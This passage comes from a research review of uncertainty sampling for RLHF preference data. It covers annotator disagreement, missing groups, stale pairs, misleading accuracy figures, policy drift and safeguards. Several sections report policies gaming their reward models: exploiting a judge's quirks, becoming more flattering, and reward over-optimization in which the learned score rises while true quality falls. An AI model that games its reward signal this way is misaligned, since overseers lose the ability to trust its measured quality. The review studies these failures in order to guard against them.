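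The InfoMax results loosely fit this explanation. On all four sets of prompts, InfoMax produced worse policies than random choice did. Its reward models were 2 to 3 points better on three sets and 5 points worse on the fourth. No trial has tested the explanation directly by changing only how the policy uses the labels.

The pool of models also matters. A rule that selects for large gaps only works if the pool produces them, as 30 models of very different sizes do. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the results got much worse, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. Oh's candidates all came from one policy, so the gaps were probably much smaller. But Asghari's candidates also came from one policy, so the pool can't fully explain the differences in results.

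The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Online training improves on offline training even with random pairs, so a method that is both online and active will show a larger gain over an offline baseline than over an online one. Oh's random baseline was online, which makes it harder to beat than the baseline used in the trial that reported a tenfold saving.

The trials also measured uncertainty differently. Oh's rule used the entropy of whole responses, which tends to be higher for longer ones, so the rule may have favored prompts that call for long answers. Asghari's committee estimated uncertainty about the preference itself.

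### Few human judges

None of the trials in the table asked people to judge responses while the selection was running. In 2017, people did supply labels for Christiano's committee, but the comparison with random choice used simulated labels. Among the recent trials, Zhao and Jun came closest by using choices that people had made earlier, but they had only one choice per pair.

Model judges are an imperfect substitute for human annotators. Qwen3-235B, which labeled the pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, agreed with humans on only 62.7% of comparisons in one test. The same judge is often used to score the final result, as in the trials by Oh and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues. A policy that has learned the judge's quirks will then look better than it is, as happened with the empty responses.

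Asghari's simulator reproduces some human inconsistency. It is a reward model trained on real human feedback, and it picks each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so two equally good responses each have a 50% chance of winning. But every choice depends on a single scale of quality, so the simulator can't show how the policy would change if uncertainty sampling selected more pairs that people disagree on because their values differ.

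## Which labeling failures carry over to human feedback

The language model trials mostly measured whether selecting which examples to label reduced the number of labels needed. Few tested for the failures found in hospitals, chemistry and moderation, so most evidence on whether those failures carry over comes from studies of preference data that didn't use uncertainty sampling. These studies can show that the conditions for a failure exist, but they usually can't show that selection makes the failure worse.

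### Pairs that divide people

A reward model can predict a preference near 50% for very different reasons.

| Reason | Example | What more labels would show |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model knows too little | Two answers in a language it has rarely seen | Possibly a clear winner |
| The responses are equally good | "Red" and "green" as colors of the rainbow | A tie |
| People want different things | A 356-word and a 53-word answer about buying a necklace | A lasting split |

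In moderation, the worry was that uncertainty sampling would fill a dataset with posts people disagree about. The same could happen with preference data, where annotators also often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five each). Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

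Few of these disagreements looked like carelessness. The researchers read a sample of the divided pairs and found that factual mistakes and other errors played a part in 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% and 44%, and more labels wouldn't settle whether a long answer is better than a short one.

But standard reward models don't seem to be uncertain about these pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether predictions close to 50% could identify pairs with strong disagreement. They measured this with AUC, which here is the chance that a divided pair gets a prediction closer to 50% than another pair does. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Their own Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public ones scored 0.40 and 0.49. Picking pairs with predictions near 50% would therefore collect slightly fewer divided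 pairs than picking at random.

One likely reason is that developers usually train on majority votes, which hide disagreement among annotators. But training on every individual vote didn't help. Another model, which predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Uncertainty sampling with this model would therefore mostly select ties, where labels are wasted, rather than disputes.

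Better models could bring the problem back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response, which raised the AUC to between 0.58 and 0.65. A model that can identify the pairs people disagree on will predict something near 50% for them, and plain uncertainty sampling will select them. To avoid this, the selection rule has to distinguish disagreement among people from gaps in what the model has learned.

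*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate a reward model's ignorance by putting a range around each response's score, as Melikidze and colleagues did. The model's size and earlier training affected the quality of the estimates most. Even perfect ranges wouldn't distinguish two responses that people find equally good from two that divide opinion, because the true preference rate is near 50% in both cases.

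Results on other subjective labels are mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) estimated irreducible uncertainty for 23 categories of emotion in text. Annotators disagreed more on categories with higher estimates, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.56 on validation data and 0.34 to 0.42 on test data. But when the researchers used the same model to select texts for labeling, BALD collapsed, while entropy and random selection remained stable.

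Active selection has also worked poorly with real crowd judgments. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models were trained on people's comparisons of behavior in simulated control tasks, and no active method beat its random counterpart. None of the methods learned much from these labels, so we can't tell whether disagreement was the cause.

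Uncertainty sampling with a standard reward model probably doesn't fill a dataset with pairs that people disagree on. Confidence is moderate because the main test used fully trained reward models, not the weak ones used to choose the first batches. The evidence is stronger that standard reward models learn a clear preference even where people share none, a related problem that doesn't depend on how pairs are selected.

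### Prompts and people that selection never reaches

A comparison can be missing from preference data because the selection rule skipped the pair, but also because nobody wrote the prompt, the policy never produced one of the responses, or the people who would have judged the pair differently weren't asked.

The best evidence concerns the responses people are asked to compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to express different values. They also had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

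For example, someone struggling with a loss might want a religious or a secular reply. If the policy writes only secular ones, no selection rule can reveal which the person prefers. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Choosing at random from the usual responses leaves the same gap, so uncertainty sampling didn't cause it.

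Selection could, however, make a gap among annotators worse. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers response A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B just as strongly. Then 74% of all judgments favor A. A reward model trained on them predicts A with fairly high confidence, so uncertainty sampling moves on to closer pairs. The prediction remains wrong for the smaller group nine times out of ten. The smaller group is overlooked like the cluster in the four-group example, but here the overlooked cases are people's preferences.

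In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) likewise argue that a single reward model for everyone favors dominant groups. Their alternative learns what different groups' judgments have in common, and it improved win rates by up to 20% over an earlier method that optimizes for the worst-off group.

The choice of annotators also affects the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. But an annotator's group is only a rough guide to their judgments, because agreement on toxicity within the groups tested ranged from 0.33 to 0.44,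 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Languages other than English are another likely gap. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models still do worse in them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared scores for the same responses in 23 languages and reports that scores were higher in lower-resource languages. If a language adds the same amount to both responses' scores, the difference between them doesn't change, so the pair's uncertainty doesn't either. The shift would matter if developers used raw scores to decide which languages needed more labels.

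Preference data almost certainly miss some responses and groups of people. It is much less clear whether uncertainty sampling widens these gaps. In the trial by Melikidze and colleagues, it shifted the data toward responses from particular models, but none of the trials described here measured its effect on languages or groups of annotators.

### Old pairs for a new reward model and a new policy

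A preference pair can become outdated in two ways, because developers replace both the reward model that selected it and the policy that wrote its responses. A hospital that replaces its neural network faces only the first problem, since the scans stay the same. Lowell and colleagues showed, for text classifiers, that replacing the model that selected the data can erase the benefit of selection. For preference data, most of the evidence is about replacing the policy.

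In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on preference pairs made from its own responses. When the pairs came from a different, 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The smaller model benefited from its own pairs in 11 of 14 settings, so poor data quality alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

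Other results depend on how much training the policy has already had. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a Mistral model with little fine-tuning learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own. For two models that already followed instructions well, the outside responses were worse. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also found cases where another model's responses worked better, and argues that the responses' quality and diversity can matter more than their source.

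A reward model may also suit one policy better than another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common algorithm for training a policy to earn high scores. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reasonably good reward models built from starting models related to the policy's raised that average to about 60, whether they scored 50 or 68 on the reward model benchmark. Results were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts.

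The main evidence for keeping old pairs comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). In each of four rounds, a policy wrote new pairs, a large reward model chose between them in place of human judges, and a smaller reward model learned from those choices. Training the smaller model on all the pairs so far worked better than training it on the newest ones alone. Some of this advantage came from having more data. But a mixture of old and new pairs, no larger than one round's data, also did slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so old pairs remained useful after the policy had changed.

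Dependence on the model that wrote the responses probably carries over to some extent, mainly when developers train a policy directly on old pairs. Old pairs seem safer for training a new reward model. Confidence in both claims is moderate. Confidence that uncertainty sampling causes any extra loss is low, because none of these studies selected pairs that way.

### Accuracy on selected pairs

Testing a reward model on uncertain pairs distorts its measured accuracy, much as verification bias does for a diagnostic test. Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurate the model can be. Suppose the more popular response wins 90% of judgments on ordinary pairs and 55% on close ones. If 10% of pairs are close, no reward model can match more than 86.5% of individual judgments. If selecting for uncertainty raises that share to 50%, the limit falls to 72.5%, so an accuracy of 70%, which would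 be mediocre on the first test set, would be close to the best possible.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) shows how the selection of cases affects measured error. It scored reward models only on the half of the cases they were most confident about. Their errors were generally smaller than on randomly selected cases, although the size of the improvement varied between datasets. If a model's error on its confident half is below its overall average, its error must be above that average on the other half, which uncertainty sampling would pick.

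Model judges add a further distortion. In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a model judge picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs that strongly divided people and 73% of those on which people agreed. When people disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A test set with many such pairs would partly measure how closely a policy's style matches the judge's.

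A fair test of the reward model still might not predict how good the resulting policy will be. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen responses, at 0.87, but predicted results after PPO training poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings on three benchmarks with rankings after PPO and found only weak correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37.

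This failure very likely carries over to human feedback, because it is mostly arithmetic. Its size in a real feedback project is unknown, since none of these studies scored the same reward models on both uncertain pairs and a random sample.

### A pool that the policy writes

A policy can drift much as the water simulations did when they started from a poor model. If the reward model overrates flattery, training produces a more flattering policy, and judges in the next round mostly compare one flattering response with another. When the policy no longer writes plain answers, judges can at best choose the less flattering response.

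Wolf and colleagues tested whether a policy recovers from such mistakes. When each round started with the previous round's policy, new labels and a better reward model didn't correct a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model, partly because its responses had become less varied. Results kept improving when each round started from the original policy instead. Blending the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

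Drift in the pool therefore almost certainly carries over to human feedback. These experiments drew their pairs without uncertainty sampling, so drift can occur without it. Uncertainty sampling could help by finding responses that the reward model has never learned to judge, or harm by concentrating labels on strange ones, and the evidence doesn't favor either possibility.

### What is different about language models

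Pretraining gives a language model much of what it needs before anyone labels a pair, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests is one reason random pairs worked so well. A model that can already tell polite answers from rude ones may need only a few examples to learn that people want polite ones. Missed regions are therefore probably less serious when the missing preference resembles those in the data. Pretraining can't help much when a preference differs between groups, because a model can recognize both kinds of answer without having learned which one a particular group wants.

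New responses in each round also allow corrections that a fixed archive of scans does not. If the policy starts writing in a way the reward model misjudges, the next random sample will include some of those responses. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, new pairs brought the reward model's scores closer to those of the simulated judge. The gains became small after three rounds, and some of the gap remained after four.

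Preferences have no single right answer, so two people who disagree might simply want different things, whereas a second specialist's reading of a scan might reveal that the first label was wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that developers must decide whether the reward model should represent an average person, a particular group or each individual. The same pair can be uninformative about the average person but very informative about a group.

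Developers train the policy to get high scores from the reward model, so the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. This is the biggest difference between human feedback and a task like tumor classification, where the classifier's mistakes don't change patients' scans.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern of over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising during training while the quality people would see rises at first and then often falls. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds with new labels, the true score stayed positive at the same distance.

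A reward model's mistake about a rare type of response can make that type common within a few rounds of training. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a type of bad response that makes up 0.1% of what the policy writes. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to every prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest score. If it imitates perfectly and nobody corrects the reward model, the bad type grows to 1.6% of responses after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. A random sample of 500 responses from the original policy would have had about a 61% chance of containing no responses of this type.

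Uncertainty sampling would catch this mistake only if the reward model's uncertainty about it were high. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that lower a response's score when its uncertainty is high, which makes the policy less likely to produce unfamiliar responses, but these methods don't penalize mistakes with low uncertainty either. Combining models may not help much. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant improvement over using the newest one.

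### Safeguards and their costs

Developers can guard against all five failures, but most of the safeguards are inferred from other fields or from arithmetic.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested on preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random share of pairs | Missed regions | Labels for easy pairs | Inferred |
| Recorded selection probabilities | Misleading measurement | Storing unselected responses | Inferred |
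| Several judges on contested pairs | Divided people | Extra labels | Partly |
| Quotas for prompts and annotators | Missed prompts and people | Recruitment | Mostly inferred |
| A random test set | Misleading measurement, drift | New labels every round | Inferred |
| New pairs each round, with old ones kept | Drift, dependence on the chooser | New labels, longer training | Yes, with a simulated judge |

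Choosing a share of the pairs at random gives every available pair some chance of being labeled. If developers buy 10,000 labels and use 10% of them on random pairs, a language that makes up 0.5% of prompts will get about five of the 1,000 random pairs. That may be enough to notice a serious problem, but not to fix it. The trials compared entirely random selection with active selection, so they don't show what share would be best. Random selection also can't cover responses that the policy never generates. Asking the model for deliberately varied responses is a better remedy for that gap, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested it. Every training method they tried learned people's differing values better from varied responses, and varied responses from one model worked better than ordinary ones from 21 models.

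Recording selection probabilities is harder for preferences than for scans, because a prompt is selected first and then a pair of responses to it. Suppose a prompt has a 20% chance of selection and its 16 responses form 120 pairs. The rule selects the top-ranked pair 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 120 at random. The top pair's overall chance is then about 18%, and every other pair's is about 0.017%. When developers weight the labels to correct for this, one of the unlikely pairs counts more than 1,000 times as much as a top pair. Recorded probabilities are therefore useful only if the rule selects pairs more evenly. Developers also need to save the prompts, the unselected responses and the version of the policy that generated the responses.

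Standard reward models are bad at identifying the contested pairs that need several judges. It may work better to ask two judges about every pair and ask three more only when those two disagree. For example, suppose people split evenly on 300 of 1,000 pairs and agree completely on the rest. Two judges will disagree on about 150 of the 300, so this method needs about 2,450 labels, compared with 5,000 for five judges on every pair. It misses the other 150 or so contested pairs because the first two judges happen to agree on them.

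Two studies have partly tested what to do with the extra votes, but neither chose its pairs by uncertainty. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Majority voting also combined an average of 3.1 ratings into one training example, so some of the gain may come from having more examples rather than from preserving disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead keeps the share of people who preferred each response and trains a reward model to predict both an average score and a spread.

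When a reward model is uncertain because it lacks data, a stronger judge may be enough. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the uncertain pairs of responses to a more capable language model during training and immediately uses its answers to update the policy. This costs less than asking people, but it can't settle a real difference in values, and the stronger model may be biased toward a particular style.

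Whether to set quotas by annotator group depends on what developers want from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that if annotators stand in for the designers, developers might expect to pick people similar to the designers. If annotators have authority of their own, like a small legislature, they should represent the public. Quotas on prompts can reserve labels for each language or topic, but this leaves fewer labels for common requests.

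Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, enough to show roughly how opinions differed. This shows that demographic quotas are practical at scale, but not how much the balance itself improves a model.

An alternative is to actively choose the annotators as well as the texts. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) did this and found that, with a large pool of annotators, the method represented minority opinions better without much loss in overall performance. The tasks were subjective classification, so the result is only indirect evidence for preference pairs.

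Some methods for preferences choose annotators by reliability instead, which could have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which annotator j chooses response A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β_j × (r(A) − r(B)) )

A higher β_j means that the person follows the shared reward more consistently. If A's reward is 1 point higher, someone with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and someone with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time. But a person with unusual values would also get a low β, however carefully they judged. Giving priority to annotators with a high β would mean asking that person less often, so developers who do this should also use quotas.

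A random test set is the simplest protection against misleading accuracy figures. Measuring an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 525 labels, or about 2,600 if developers want the same precision for each of five annotator groups. They also need a new set after each round, because the old one contains responses from a policy that has since changed. The test set should include responses from late in training, when the policy has had the most opportunity to exploit the reward model. People have to judge those responses because the reward model's score can't reveal the exploitation.
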